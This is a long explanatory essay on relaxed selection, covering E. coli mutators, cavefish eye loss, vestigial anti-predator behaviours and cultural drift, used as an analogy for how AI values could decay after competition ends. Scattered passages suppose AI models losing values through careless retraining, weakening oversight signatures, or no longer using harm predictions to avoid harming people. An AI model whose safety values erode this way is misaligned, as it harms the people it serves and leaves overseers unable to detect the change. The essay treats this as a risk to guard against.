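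### Abilities that outlasted their use

Damage to genes does not always destroy the ability they support. Grant and colleagues compared 345 genes that *E. coli* uses more without oxygen with 227 that it uses more with oxygen. By generation 50,000, the mutators had 836 mutations in the genes for life without oxygen and 333 in the others. The difference was significant even after the researchers adjusted for gene length, so selection had clearly relaxed on the unused genes.

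The researchers then made evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors in flasks without oxygen. The evolved bacteria did better in 23 of 31 comparisons, and the mutators did not do consistently worse than the rest. Grant and colleagues think the ability to grow without oxygen survived because it uses much of the same machinery as growth with oxygen, which selection continued to maintain. At generation 50,000, they tested only nine populations, because the other three had changed in ways that made the competitions unreliable.

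An unused ability can also last a long time and then vanish quickly. Six of the founding populations could digest the sugar arabinose, which is absent from the flasks. One of these, called Ara+3, became a mutator before generation 3,000 but kept the ability for about 80,000 generations. At generation 80,000, a routine check found that one of about a hundred colonies lacked it. At 80,500, about half the colonies lacked it, and at 80,767, all 54 did. The mutation that removed the ability doesn't affect fitness on glucose, so the experiment's researchers infer that it spread by hitchhiking, which means it was in the same genome as a beneficial mutation.

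Resistance to antibiotics, which the bacteria never encountered during the experiment, declined much sooner. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2019), Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues found ten times as many cases of increased sensitivity as of increased resistance. Most of the change came in the first 2,000 generations. A normal population would have fixed about two neutral mutations in that time, so mutation accumulation is unlikely to explain the decline.

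Bringing selection back did not reliably restore the lost resistance. Card, LaBar and colleagues (2019), in *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance after decades of relaxed selection*, exposed the ancestor and its descendants to antibiotics. The descendants generally remained less resistant than the ancestor, and some had become less able to evolve resistance. If AI values decayed similarly, a return of competition or regulation might not restore them.

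Recent work suggests that good performance at a familiar task can hide such changes. Favate, Skalenko and colleagues (2023), in *Linking genotypic and phenotypic changes in the E. coli long-term evolution experiment*, measured 196 chemicals inside the bacteria. During growth on glucose, the mutators did not stand out as a group, even though they had at least ten times as many mutations as the others. Chihoub, Pintard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation*, studied mutations in the enzyme that reads genes. In better-adapted bacteria, these mutations had smaller effects on fitness, but their side effects were more severe and widespread.

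### Copying accuracy as a trait

The normal populations kept so many unused abilities because they copied their genomes accurately. At one mutation per thousand copies, a line accumulates at most about 50 neutral mutations in 50,000 generations. But copying accuracy can itself decline, and at the highest rate that Leiby and Marx cite for the mutators, 0.06 per generation, a line would accumulate about 3,000.

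The drift-barrier hypothesis explains what limits the accuracy of DNA copying. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours better repair. As Lynch explains, each improvement leaves fewer errors to prevent, so the next one brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the benefit is too small for selection to outweigh random genetic drift.

The load formula, e^(−U), shows where this happens. U is the number of new harmful mutations per generation. In an asexual line, a fault that raises U by a small amount ΔU eventually lowers fitness by about ΔU. Selection can remove the fault only if this reduction is greater than roughly 1/N, where N is the effective population size.

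Suppose U is 0.001 and a fault raises it by 10%. The fault lowers fitness by 0.0001, so selection can remove it in populations larger than about 10,000. If better repair had already reduced U to 0.0001, the same 10% fault would lower fitness by only 0.00001, and selection could remove it only in populations larger than about 100,000. A population ten times larger can therefore keep its copying about ten times more accurate. If the population shrinks, accuracy should decline until errors are again common enough for selection to act on them.

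Measurements across species broadly fit this prediction. Lynch reports that mutation rates fall roughly in proportion as effective population size rises, and that size varies a thousandfold between species. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found the same inverse relationship in 14 species for mutations that add or remove pieces of DNA.

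Factors other than population size also affect mutation rates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) notes that accurate copying takes time and energy, and that beneficial mutations can favour a higher rate. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* (2026) points out that humans have one of the highest mutation rates per generation but, despite being far less numerous than bacteria, one of the lowest per cell division.

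The number of individuals can also be a poor guide to the strength of drift. Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026) studied two of Lenski's populations in *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*. In one, drift became 1.5 to 5 times stronger than the daily transfers alone would cause, mainly because cells came to differ more in how many descendants they left.

### How the mutators lost their accuracy

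Faults that multiply the mutation rate by 100 took over in half of Lenski's populations, although selection should easily remove such faults from populations of millions of cells. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, date the first to before generation 3,000 and the last to about generation 35,000. They attribute the spread to hitchhiking. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so a faulty repair gene stays in the same genome as the mutations it causes. If one of those mutations greatly improves growth on glucose, the fault spreads with it, and the damage to unused abilities comes later.

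Competition therefore helped destroy the accuracy that protected unused abilities. AI developers in a race could have a similar problem. A company that skipped checks on its models' values might release a better product sooner, and others might then copy its whole training process, which lacks those checks. The end of the race would remove this pressure, but a developer with few separate lines of models would have fewer chances to notice and discard a bad training process.

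The mutation rate later fell in three of the six mutator populations. In one of them, the high rate came from an extra copy of a short repeated sequence in a DNA repair gene. Cells easily gain or lose such repeats, and a mutation that restored the original number took over the population at about generation 42,000. Better repair slows further damage but doesn't reverse earlier mutations. Likewise, a developer that fixed a careless retraining process would still have an AI with altered values, unless it had an intact copy to restore.

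*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022) reports that after researchers deleted a major repair system from asexual populations, some quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means. The paper also suggests that when one layer of protection improves, selection on the other layers can relax, because fitness depends on the total number of errors. An AI developer that adopted a very reliable automated check might similarly let its older checks lapse, and then have little protection if the new one failed.

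## How cavefish lost their eyes

Lenski's bacteria lost some unused abilities because the loss helped them grow, and others because selection no longer removed the mutations that damaged them. Biologists have argued since Darwin about which process caused cave animals to lose their eyes. Darwin could not see how a useless eye would harm an animal in the dark, so he attributed the loss "wholly to disuse". In the species that biologists know best, selection seems to have caused much of the loss, which makes cave animals a less clear example of passive decay than Darwin's explanation suggests.

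The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small freshwater fish. Its river populations can see, while populations in at least 30 caves have lost most or all of their eyes and pigment. The two forms still interbreed, so researchers can cross them and trace their differences to regions of the genome. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) compared 248 genomes from 18 caves and eight surface sites. They concluded that fish from two separate river lineages entered caves about 160,000 to 190,000 generations ago and became cavefish independently.

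There are three main explanations for the missing eyes. In the first, mutations that damage the eye do no harm in the dark, so they accumulate by chance. In the second, eyes use energy, and fish without them have more left for growth and breeding. The third is pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. If a mutation improves a cavefish's sense of taste but damages its eyes, selection for better feeding will also produce blindness. The second and third explanations need no new source of selection, because river fish also benefit from saving energy and finding food. For river fish, the value of sight outweighs both benefits.

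### What an eye costs

Darwin doubted that useless eyes were harmful, but this went untested for a long time because the energy an eye uses is hard to measure. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* that vision takes 15% of the resting energy of a one-gram fish and 5% of that of an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. Susan Milius reported for *Science News* that the researchers kept eyes and brains alive outside the body with artificial blood and measured their oxygen use. William Jeffery, a leading cavefish biologist, told Milius that he had expected vision to use more energy than this if energy was a key cause of eye loss.

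An eye needs more energy in a cave. *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus* (Protas, Conrad and colleagues, 2007) reports that a vertebrate's retina uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light. The retina also uses energy to replace about a tenth of the light-sensitive discs in its light-sensing cells every day.

One objection is that cavefish embryos still build eyes, which look almost normal after a day and then degenerate. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* (Rétaux and Casane, 2013) suggests that the embryos cannot skip this step, because the cells that will form the retina start out mixed with those that will form the rest of the forebrain. Any energy saved must come mainly from not maintaining an adult eye. It is also unclear how hungry the fish are. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean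 life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) notes that Charles Breder, who studied these caves closely, doubted that food was short, although darkness makes any food harder to find.

### More taste buds, no lens

The best evidence for a developmental link concerns Hedgehog, a family of signalling proteins that help lay out an embryo's head. Cavefish embryos produce Hedgehog over a wider area than river fish embryos do. Rétaux and Casane review experiments in which this stronger signal enlarged the jaws and increased the number of taste buds, but also caused lens cells to die. When researchers put a river fish's lens into a cavefish embryo, the embryo grew an eye. When they put a cavefish's lens into a river fish, that fish's eye degenerated.

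These experiments show how an eye can fail, but they don't show that selection for better feeding caused the loss. The Hedgehog genes lie outside the regions of the genome that Protas and colleagues linked to eye size, so the responsible mutations must be elsewhere, perhaps in genes that control Hedgehog. Protas and colleagues found that only half of the 12 eye regions overlapped with regions that affect jaws, teeth or taste buds. The other half explained 23% of the variation in eye size, compared with 9% for the overlapping half.

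Researchers have proposed a similar link between small eyes and a tendency to swim towards vibrations, which helps cavefish find food. Two regions of the genome affect both traits. In *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, Borowsky (2013) objects that each region could contain separate genes for the two traits. He thinks that drift, direct selection and pleiotropy probably all contributed to eye loss.

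### Which way the variants push

Protas and colleagues tested for selection without measuring any disadvantage of having eyes, using a test adapted from one by the geneticist Allen Orr. They crossed cavefish with river fish and compared the genomes and bodies of up to 539 of the grandchildren. For each region of the genome that affected a trait, they checked whether the cave variant made the trait larger or smaller.

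Protas and colleagues concluded that selection had reduced the eyes of cavefish, while pigment had declined through drift or as a side effect of selection on other traits. Selection against eyes would have favoured only variants that shrink them. Under drift alone, a variant's effect on eye size would not have influenced whether it spread, so some variants that enlarge the eye should have become common in the cave by luck. At all 12 regions affecting the eye or lens, the cave variant reduced size. At the 13 regions affecting the number of pigment cells, eight cave variants reduced the number and five increased it. A difference this large between the two traits would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

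Culver and colleagues point out that the pattern in this test may reflect which mutations arise rather than which ones selection favours. If mutations enlarged and shrank eyes equally often, drift alone would produce 12 reductions out of 12 only once in 4,096 times. But random damage to a complex organ probably shrinks it more often than it enlarges it. If 90% of mutations shrank the eye, drift alone would produce 12 out of 12 about 28% of the time. The comparison with pigment helps only if mutations affecting pigment are biased to a similar degree, which nobody has established.

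Genome sequences provide separate evidence. In a selective sweep, a beneficial variant spreads quickly, carrying neighbouring DNA with it and leaving a stretch of the genome with unusually little variation. In the 2023 study, regions linked to eye size contained 23% of all genes, 26% of the genes with signs of selection only in caves, and 35% of the genes that seemed to have changed under selection in both lineages. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, but the regions are broad, and many genes in them may have nothing to do with eyes.

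### Damage that came after the eye had gone

Cavefish given lenses from river fish had eyes that looked much better, but the fish still could not see. Rétaux and Casane attribute this to damage in other genes needed for vision. They propose that selection favoured some of the first mutations that shrank the eye, and that drift then let damage build up in genes that no longer mattered.

Several surveys of broken genes support the second part of this account. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* identifies 512 genes with apparently broken versions found in cavefish but not in river fish, and vision genes are over-represented among them. SMBE, a society for molecular evolution researchers, describes a 2025 study by Emma Roback and colleagues of mutations that cut a protein short. In some cave populations, up to 30% of these mutations had become common, compared with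 less than 2% in any river population. Most of the pattern fitted relaxed selection, but a few affected genes, including *pde6c*, also showed signs of positive selection. When the researchers disabled *pde6c* in river fish, the fish had smaller eyes and responded less to visual movement.

Genes for vision can stay intact in animals that live in the dark. Carlini, Satish and Fong (2013), in *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, studied small cave crustaceans with tiny or missing eyes. The crustaceans' genes for light-sensitive proteins were less active than those of their surface relatives but still intact, perhaps because the proteins have another function.

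Culver and colleagues call the choice between selection and neutral mutation a false dichotomy. Neutral mutations will accumulate in any gene that no longer matters, and selection will act on any variant that affects fitness. Most studies have looked for only one process and shown that it could have happened, which doesn't rule out the other. The useful question is how much each contributed, which depends on their relative strengths.

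### Selection, immigration and mutation in one model

Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, built a model to compare those strengths. Unlike simpler accounts, it includes the river fish that keep entering the caves and bringing in genes for sight.

The basic version follows one gene with a sighted version and a blind version. Let q be the share of copies in the cave that are blind, and Q the share in the river. A fish with two blind copies has fitness 1 + s, a fish with one has 1 + hs, and a fish with none has 1. Each generation, selection first changes q to

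q₁ = [(1 + s)q² + (1 + hs)q(1 − q)] / [(1 + s)q² + 2(1 + hs)q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²].

Then river fish arrive and make up a share m of the adults:

q₂ = (1 − m)q₁ + mQ.

Finally, a share u of the sighted copies mutate into blind ones:

q′ = q₂ + u(1 − q₂).

Suppose blindness is recessive, so only fish with two blind copies lose their sight (h = 0). River fish make up 1% of the cave's adults each generation, 1% of copies in the river are blind, and one sighted copy in a million mutates into a blind one each generation. The table shows the eventual share of blind copies in the cave.

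| Advantage of blindness, s | Cave starts with 1% blind copies | Cave starts with 20% blind copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 96% |

When blind copies of the gene start at 1%, a 10% advantage for blindness has almost no effect, because only one fish in 10,000 has two blind copies and gets the benefit. Immigration cancels the small gain. If blind copies somehow passed about 10%, selection would make them the large majority. Starting from 1%, they need an advantage of about 25%, or 25 times the immigration rate, to spread.

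Without selection, gene copies that cause blindness become the majority only if fewer than about one in a million fish per generation are immigrants from the river. In a cave with 1,000 fish, that is one immigrant every thousand generations. Estimates for these caves range from one immigrant per 10,000 fish to one per 100, so neutral mutation alone could hardly have made the cavefish blind.

Blindness spreads more easily if one blind copy of a gene has half the effect of two. If a single gene causes blindness, a fully blind fish then needs an advantage of about four times the immigration rate. If 12 genes contribute equally, each receives only a twelfth of the advantage, so the fish needs about 48 times the immigration rate. At the estimated immigration rates, that is an advantage of roughly 0.005 to 0.5. The upper part of this range is high, but biologists have measured selection of 0.02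 to 0.7 in other wild species.

An advantage near the top of the range should be easy to detect, yet an earlier laboratory experiment found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish in the dark. Cartwright and colleagues suggest an explanation that the zoologist Ray Lankester proposed about ninety years before them. Sighted fish may swim towards light and leave the cave. Blind fish would then become more common in the cave even if they survived no better than sighted fish.

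The age of the populations supports selection less strongly than immigration does, because the argument from immigration does not depend on the date. Under drift alone, a gene has a chance of about 1 − e^(−ut) of losing its function in t generations, where u is the rate per generation of mutations that disable it. Cartwright and colleagues assumed that the fish had been in caves for about five million generations, long enough for neutral decay in an isolated cave. The newer date of around 175,000 generations lowers the chance for any one gene to 16% if u is one in a million. But Culver and colleagues cite work that puts u at about one in 100,000, which would raise the chance to 83%.

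### Costs that depend on the environment

Lahti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cost. An organism with a trait bears its constitutive cost in every environment. For example, some mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered version of an enzyme that their nerves need. The altered enzyme works less well even without insecticide, and resistant mosquitoes are smaller and less likely to survive the winter. Such costs can shrink if later mutations compensate for them. In one population of potato beetles, a cost of insecticide resistance fell between 1999 and 2005.

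A contingent cost arises only in some environments. For example, sticklebacks are small fish that moved from the sea into lakes, and developing armour plates slows their growth in fresh water but not in salt water. An eye in a cave has both kinds of cost, because the retina uses energy everywhere but uses more in the dark.

How much of a useless trait survives also depends on how much it reduces fitness. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* describes arthropods that no longer reproduce sexually. Females seem to have lost more of their sexual traits than males, probably because these traits still reduce females' fitness, while males are too rare for selection to have much effect on theirs.

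An AI system's values might still use computing power, slow the system down or limit its capabilities once nothing rewards it for holding them. A model that checks its answers for honesty uses extra computation with or without competitors, which is a constitutive cost. Other disadvantages might appear only after competition ends. A company with rivals may gain customers from a model that admits the company's mistakes, but an institution without rivals might see the same candour as a nuisance. Training for some other skill could also weaken a value as a side effect, much as stronger Hedgehog signals destroy the lens in cavefish. If a value had no disadvantages, only copying errors would threaten it.

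Immigration suggests one way to preserve a value that puts models at a slight disadvantage. Suppose an institution replaced 1% of its lines of models with copies of an archived ancestor in every round of retraining. The arithmetic is simpler than for fish because models do not mate. Lines that had dropped the value would become the majority only if dropping it gave them an advantage of more than about 2%.

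Researchers could estimate these costs by training pairs of models that differ in one value and comparing their performance, but the results would depend on the test conditions. *Reversed evolution of grazer resistance to cyanobacteria* describes lake animals that lost their resistance to harmful cyanobacteria after the cyanobacteria declined. On food without cyanobacteria, the older, resistant animals multiplied about as fast as the newer ones, so a test on that food alone would have shown no cost of resistance.

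## Animal behaviours that outlast their purpose

An animal grows and maintains its eyes whether or not it uses them, but it may carry a behavioural disposition all its life and act on it only when something triggers it. An AI system's values are like behavioural dispositions in this respect. A model that would refuse to help with a crime does nothing unusual until someone asks for that help.

Biologists have often noticed that, under relaxed selection, behaviours last longer than the body parts and chemical defences that go with them. Jack Rayner, Samantha Sturiale and Nathan Bailey review these cases in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*. They call a behaviour vestigial if selection once maintained it but it no longer benefits the animal, even if the animal performs it as often as ever. Biologists usually expect behaviour to evolve before anatomy, but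 Lahti and colleagues suggest that traits under relaxed selection may be an important exception.

### Squirrels in places without snakes

California ground squirrels share much of their range with rattlesnakes and with gopher snakes, which have no venom. Both snakes eat squirrel pups. Adult squirrels often confront a snake by stretching out and staring at it, waving their tails and throwing sand at it with their front paws. Many also have blood that protects them by binding rattlesnake venom. Pups born in a laboratory recognised a gopher snake at about 40 days old, on the first day they showed signs of seeing patterns, so the squirrels do not have to learn that snakes are dangerous.

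Some populations of California ground squirrels have lived without rattlesnakes or gopher snakes for an estimated 70,000 to 300,000 years. In *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, Coss and Biardi (1997) compared 40 adults from five sites where snakes were rare or absent with 40 from five sites where they were common. Each squirrel spent five minutes with a caged rattlesnake and five minutes with a caged gopher snake, five days apart. All 80 squirrels bristled their tails and became jumpy when they noticed the snake. The two groups threw sand and waved their tails about equally often.

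The behaviour had still changed in squirrels from sites with few snakes. They bristled their tails more, a sign of stress, and spent more time within striking range of the gopher snake. Watching, signalling and sand-throwing tended to go together in several combinations in squirrels from sites with many snakes, but these combinations had mostly disappeared in the other group. Coss and Biardi suggest that squirrels under less stress make better decisions near a snake. *Physiological Stress Integrates Resistance to Rattlesnake Venom* (2020) also describes squirrels from areas with few rattlesnakes as more willing to approach snakes and less well defended against them.

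The evidence that the squirrels' alarm persisted is stronger than the evidence that it remained specific to snakes. The adults from sites with few snakes were not tested with a cat, so they might have reacted this way to any strange animal. Coss and Biardi also tested ten young squirrels with a gopher snake and a cat, and these squirrels waved their tails only at the snake, but they came from a population that lives among snakes.

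Resistance to venom declined much faster. *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)* (Smith, Coss and colleagues, 1993) reports about 59% less resistance in a population that had lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 9,000 years. At that rate, resistance would halve every 7,000 years and fall to about 0.1% of its original level after 70,000. This is consistent with Lahti and colleagues' report that squirrels in the Lake Tahoe area have lost nearly all their resistance after about 70,000 years without rattlesnakes, but still throw sand at the snakes.

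Arctic ground squirrels, whose ancestors have lived without snakes for about three million years, have neither defence. In *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System*, Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings (1990) gave laboratory-born Arctic squirrels and California squirrels with no experience of snakes ten-minute encounters with a gopher snake and with a rat. In a burrow, the California squirrels threw more than twice as much sand at the snake as at the rat. The Arctic squirrels treated the two animals alike, and above ground they came closer to the snake, which sometimes struck them. They still used many of the same movements as the California squirrels. In another test, several Arctic squirrels ignored a rattlesnake but threw sand vigorously at a cat, which looks somewhat like the lynx that hunts them in the wild. They could still throw sand in defence but had lost the ability to recognise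 snakes as a reason to do so.

### Birds that still reject foreign eggs

In Africa, the diederik cuckoo lays eggs in the nests of village weavers, which then raise the cuckoo's young. The cuckoo's eggs look like weaver eggs, but each female weaver lays eggs that closely match each other and differ in colour and spotting from those of other females. This helps her recognise a foreign egg and throw it out.

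People brought village weavers to Hispaniola more than 200 years ago and to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a cuckoo that mimics their eggs. After more than 100 generations on Hispaniola and about 60 on Mauritius, the weavers' eggs varied more within each nest and less between females than they had before. In *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, Lahti (2006) swapped one egg in each of nearly 400 nests on the two islands and in Africa to test whether the birds had also become worse at recognising foreign eggs.

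Weavers on Hispaniola at first seemed to have lost some of their ability to recognise foreign eggs. When either the foreign egg or the bird's own eggs were spotted and the other plain, weavers in The Gambia rejected 55% of the foreign eggs and those on Hispaniola only 15%. Cruz and Wiley, in *The decline of an adaptation* (1989), had found similarly low rates on Hispaniola and suggested that the behaviour had declined. But eggs on Hispaniola vary less in colour, which makes a foreign egg harder to spot. Lahti therefore painted some of the eggs on Hispaniola in colours common in Africa and took South African eggs to Mauritius. When the foreign egg differed from the bird's own eggs by the same amount, island and African birds were equally likely to reject it. The island birds had kept the ability to recognise foreign eggs, but their own eggs had lost much of the distinctive appearance that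 made it useful.

The signature may not have decayed passively. Lahti reports in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color* (2008) that the island birds' eggs have become a stronger blue-green, possibly as an adaptation to sunlight. Recognising eggs might also still be useful if weavers lay in each other's nests. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* (2014) proposes that defences against a bird's own species can explain why some birds reject other species' eggs. Lahti doubts that this explains the weavers' behaviour, because the same threat should have preserved their egg signatures too.

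*Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* (2014) describes a similar pattern in the red-billed leiothrix, a songbird that people introduced to Hawaii in the early twentieth century. Its eggs changed there, but its readiness to reject foreign eggs did not. *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations* (2020) shows how easily a test can miss an ability that has survived. Plain prinias on Taiwan accepted 95% of white model eggs, compared with 36% on the mainland, so the Taiwan birds seemed to have lost their defence. But when researchers used real eggs from another species, both populations rejected about 71%.

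An AI system could likewise keep a disposition and lose what makes it effective. Suppose a model obeys only instructions that carry its operators' signature, and competition has given rivals a reason to forge instructions. After competition ends, the operators might become careless about how they sign. The model would still refuse any forgery it recognised but would recognise fewer of them, so asking it whether it would obey a forgery would not reveal the problem. Researchers could use Lahti's method to test the current model and an archived one on the same forgeries, first with the old signatures and then with the new ones. If both models did well with the old signatures and badly with the new ones, the change in signatures would be the cause.

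### Costly behaviours, and one that disappeared

A squirrel that never meets a snake loses little by keeping the ability to recognise one. But some behaviours have persisted even though they probably reduce fitness. Trinidadian guppies swim in schools for protection, but schooling makes it harder for each fish to defend a patch of food. Researchers moved guppies from a stream with many predators to one with few. Rayner and colleagues report that after 16 years, or about 50 generations, the males had become more brightly coloured and the females' reproduction had changed, but the fish schooled as before. Fifty generations may have been too few, since defences against predators had weakened in another population after about 100.

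Male field crickets in Hawaii attract females by rubbing their wings together, but the song also attracts a fly whose larvae live as parasites on the crickets. Mutations that change the wings have made many males silent, which protects them from the fly. These males still make the singing movements, which use energy, and were making them as much as ever at least 50 generations after silent males first appeared.

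Water fleas lost a behaviour much faster. Some swim away from light when they smell fish. Researchers hatched dormant eggs from lake sediment laid down before, during and after a period when fish ate many water fleas. Six of ten clones from that period responded to the smell, but only one of ten from about ten years later did. The samples are small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Rayner and colleagues also cite an endangered species that lost its defences within 13 generations after conservationists moved it to an island to protect it.

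The water fleas' history may explain why their response could vanish so quickly. None of the ten clones from about three years before the period of heavy predation had the response, so some water fleas probably still lacked it when the fish declined. In that case, the population could lose it without new mutations. By contrast, Coss and Biardi think that long selection by snakes left the squirrels with almost no genetic variation in snake recognition. All 195 squirrels in earlier laboratory studies had also recognised snakes.

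The same difference could matter for AI. A value that every line of models held when competition ended could disappear only through new errors in retraining. If some lines already lacked the value, an institution could also lose it by retiring the lines that held it.

### Why behaviours might last longer

These behaviours may persist because animals rarely perform them. Suppose a useless behaviour lowers an animal's fitness by 5% when triggered, but is triggered in only one animal in a thousand. On average, it lowers fitness by 0.005%. Selection works poorly against effects smaller than 1/(2N) in a population of N, so chance would outweigh this reduction in any population much smaller than 10,000. An eye that lowered every fish's fitness by 5% would be under selection a thousand times as strong.

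Selection also cannot repair a behaviour that animals never perform, so mutations can damage it, though this may take a long time. The table applies the cavefish formula, with the same two mutation rates, to a gene that serves only the unused behaviour, assuming that squirrels breed once a year.

| Time without snakes | Chance of loss at one in a million per generation | Chance of loss at one in 100,000 |
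|---|---|---|
| 9,000 years | 1% | 9% |
| 70,000 years | 7% | 50% |
| 300,000 years | 26% | 95% |
| 3 million years | 95% | nearly 100% |

At the lower rate, slow neutral decay could explain why California squirrels still recognise snakes and Arctic squirrels don't. At the higher rate, or if recognition needs many genes of its own, something else has probably protected it. Venom resistance declined too fast for neutral decay at either rate to explain easily, which suggests that selection acted against it. The squirrels may therefore have kept the behaviour longer because it reduced their fitness less, and a physical trait with an equally small effect might have lasted just as long.

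A second explanation is that the behaviour still protects animals against another enemy. According to the multi-predator hypothesis, one remaining predator can maintain defences against several others. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* (2023) summarises studies of kangaroos and wallabies in which species that lost all their predators soon lost their defences, while those that lost only one or two changed little. The remaining predator may also reshape the defence. Smith and colleagues studied squirrels that had lived without rattlesnakes for about 60,000 years but still met gopher snakes. These squirrels harassed the gopher snake more than the rattlesnake, perhaps because their ancestors no longer risked mistaking a rattlesnake for a gopher snake. If fraudsters kept trying to manipulate AI models after competition ended, the models might likewise stay resistant to manipulation, but mainly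 to the methods the fraudsters used.

The third explanation, which Lahti and colleagues call buttressing pleiotropy, is that a useless behaviour relies on the same biological machinery as useful ones. The nerve circuits that move a cricket's wings are closely integrated with those for other behaviours, so a mutation that stopped the singing movements might disrupt those too. Weavers may use the same parts of the brain to recognise eggs and to see other things, whereas the tissue that colours their eggshells has no other known function.

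This explanation is plausible but has little direct support. In 2009, Lahti and colleagues wrote that nobody had directly demonstrated buttressing pleiotropy in a natural population. In 2022, Rayner and colleagues still found no in-depth genetic analysis of vestigial behaviours, and most proposed explanations lacked evidence. Researchers could test for shared machinery by checking whether selection still removes harmful mutations from the genes behind a useless behaviour. Lahti and colleagues mention such evidence for the photosynthesis genes of a parasitic plant. However, a positive result could also mean that the trait has a hidden use.

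The wider claim that behaviours outlast physical traits is also uncertain, because Rayner and colleagues knew of no quantitative analysis of it. Researchers discovered many of the known cases by chance, and a behaviour that persists without a purpose is more likely to attract attention than one that has disappeared. Behaviour also varies more from one occasion to the next than anatomy does, so a gradual decline is harder to detect.

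If shared machinery protects behaviours, AI values that depend on general competence should last longer than isolated rules. A model that avoids harming people by predicting the consequences of its actions also needs that ability for planning. A rule against discussing one chemical may use little that the model needs for other tasks, so retraining could erase it without making the model worse at them. The experiments on further training discussed later bear on whether safety behaviour in current models is tied to their capabilities in this way.

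But shared machinery may preserve an ability without preserving how an animal uses it. The bushcrickets that reproduce without mating can still hear, yet the females barely respond to the song of males from a closely related species. Similarly, a model could keep its ability to predict harm, because planning requires it, but stop using those predictions to avoid harming people.

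## Human culture under weak selection, and Robin Hanson's forecast for digital minds

Squirrels inherit their wariness of snakes genetically, but people learn most of their norms from one another. AI models also learn their norms, largely from what people have written, so human culture may be the nearest parallel to AI values. The economist Robin Hanson believes that selection on human norms has weakened greatly over the past three centuries and that the norms have become worse as a result. He thinks AI systems could inherit this problem.

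### Norms that individuals cannot change alone

Cultural evolution is natural selection acting on what people learn from each other. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder gives the example of hunters whose arrows differ in length. Hunters with better arrows catch more food, so they are more likely to survive and others are more likely to copy them. This selection happens within a culture, because any hunter can try a longer arrow.

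Other traits vary only between cultures. Hanson explained the difference by comparing cultures with companies and species in an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. An employee can't ignore the company's rules about paperwork, so selection acts on those rules only when companies with different rules compete. Members of a species must share the features that let them mate, and these features evolve as some species multiply and others die out. Law and moral pressure hold people to shared norms about marriage, schooling and government in much the same way.

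Hanson thinks selection between such units matters more than selection within them. He points out that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats with many small species, such as reefs and rainforests, than from large open ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. But reefs and rainforests differ from other habitats in many ways besides fragmentation. The evidence from European history is mixed. Vallinder cites historians who attribute the Industrial Revolution partly to competition between Europe's many states, but one of them, Mokyr, also emphasises that scholars across those states shared a language and exchanged ideas.

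### What changed after 1700

In Hanson's model, a culture must stay inside an adaptive region, the range of norms that let it survive and grow. Whether it stays there depends on four conditions, and he thinks all four have worsened. The figures are his rough estimates.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, whose elites share one culture |
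| Selection among cultures | War, famine and disease destroyed those that failed | Wealth, health and peace keep most of them alive |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
| Change in norms | Slow, because people tried to keep their traditions | Fast, because activists and youth movements seek change |

Selection among cultures could weaken as their number falls, by the same arithmetic that applies to Lenski's bacteria. Among N asexual lines, selection can remove a fault only if the fault lowers fitness by more than about 1/N. If cultures behaved like such lines, selection among 100,000 of them could remove a norm that slowed a culture's growth by about 0.001% per generation. Among 100 cultures, the norm would have to slow growth by about 1%. Real cultures merge and copy each other, so these figures are only an illustration.

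The third row has no close counterpart in the laboratory experiments, where conditions stayed much the same. If its environment keeps changing, a culture can become poorly suited to it even if it passes on its norms perfectly. The same could happen to an AI system with perfectly preserved values.

Selection among cultures may have weakened less than Hanson believes. Vallinder lists five forms of competition between groups: war, survival in harsh conditions, migration, birth rates and the imitation of successful groups. Peace and wealth weaken the first two, but people still move to successful countries and copy their institutions. Migration and imitation also make cultures more alike, and migrants who choose a country for its wages aren't choosing it for norms that can sustain it for centuries.

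### Does falling fertility show drift?

Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. He attributes it to about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a great deal of attention. He predicts that population will shrink, innovation will stop and the dominant culture will decline as the Roman Empire did. Insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, would then replace it.

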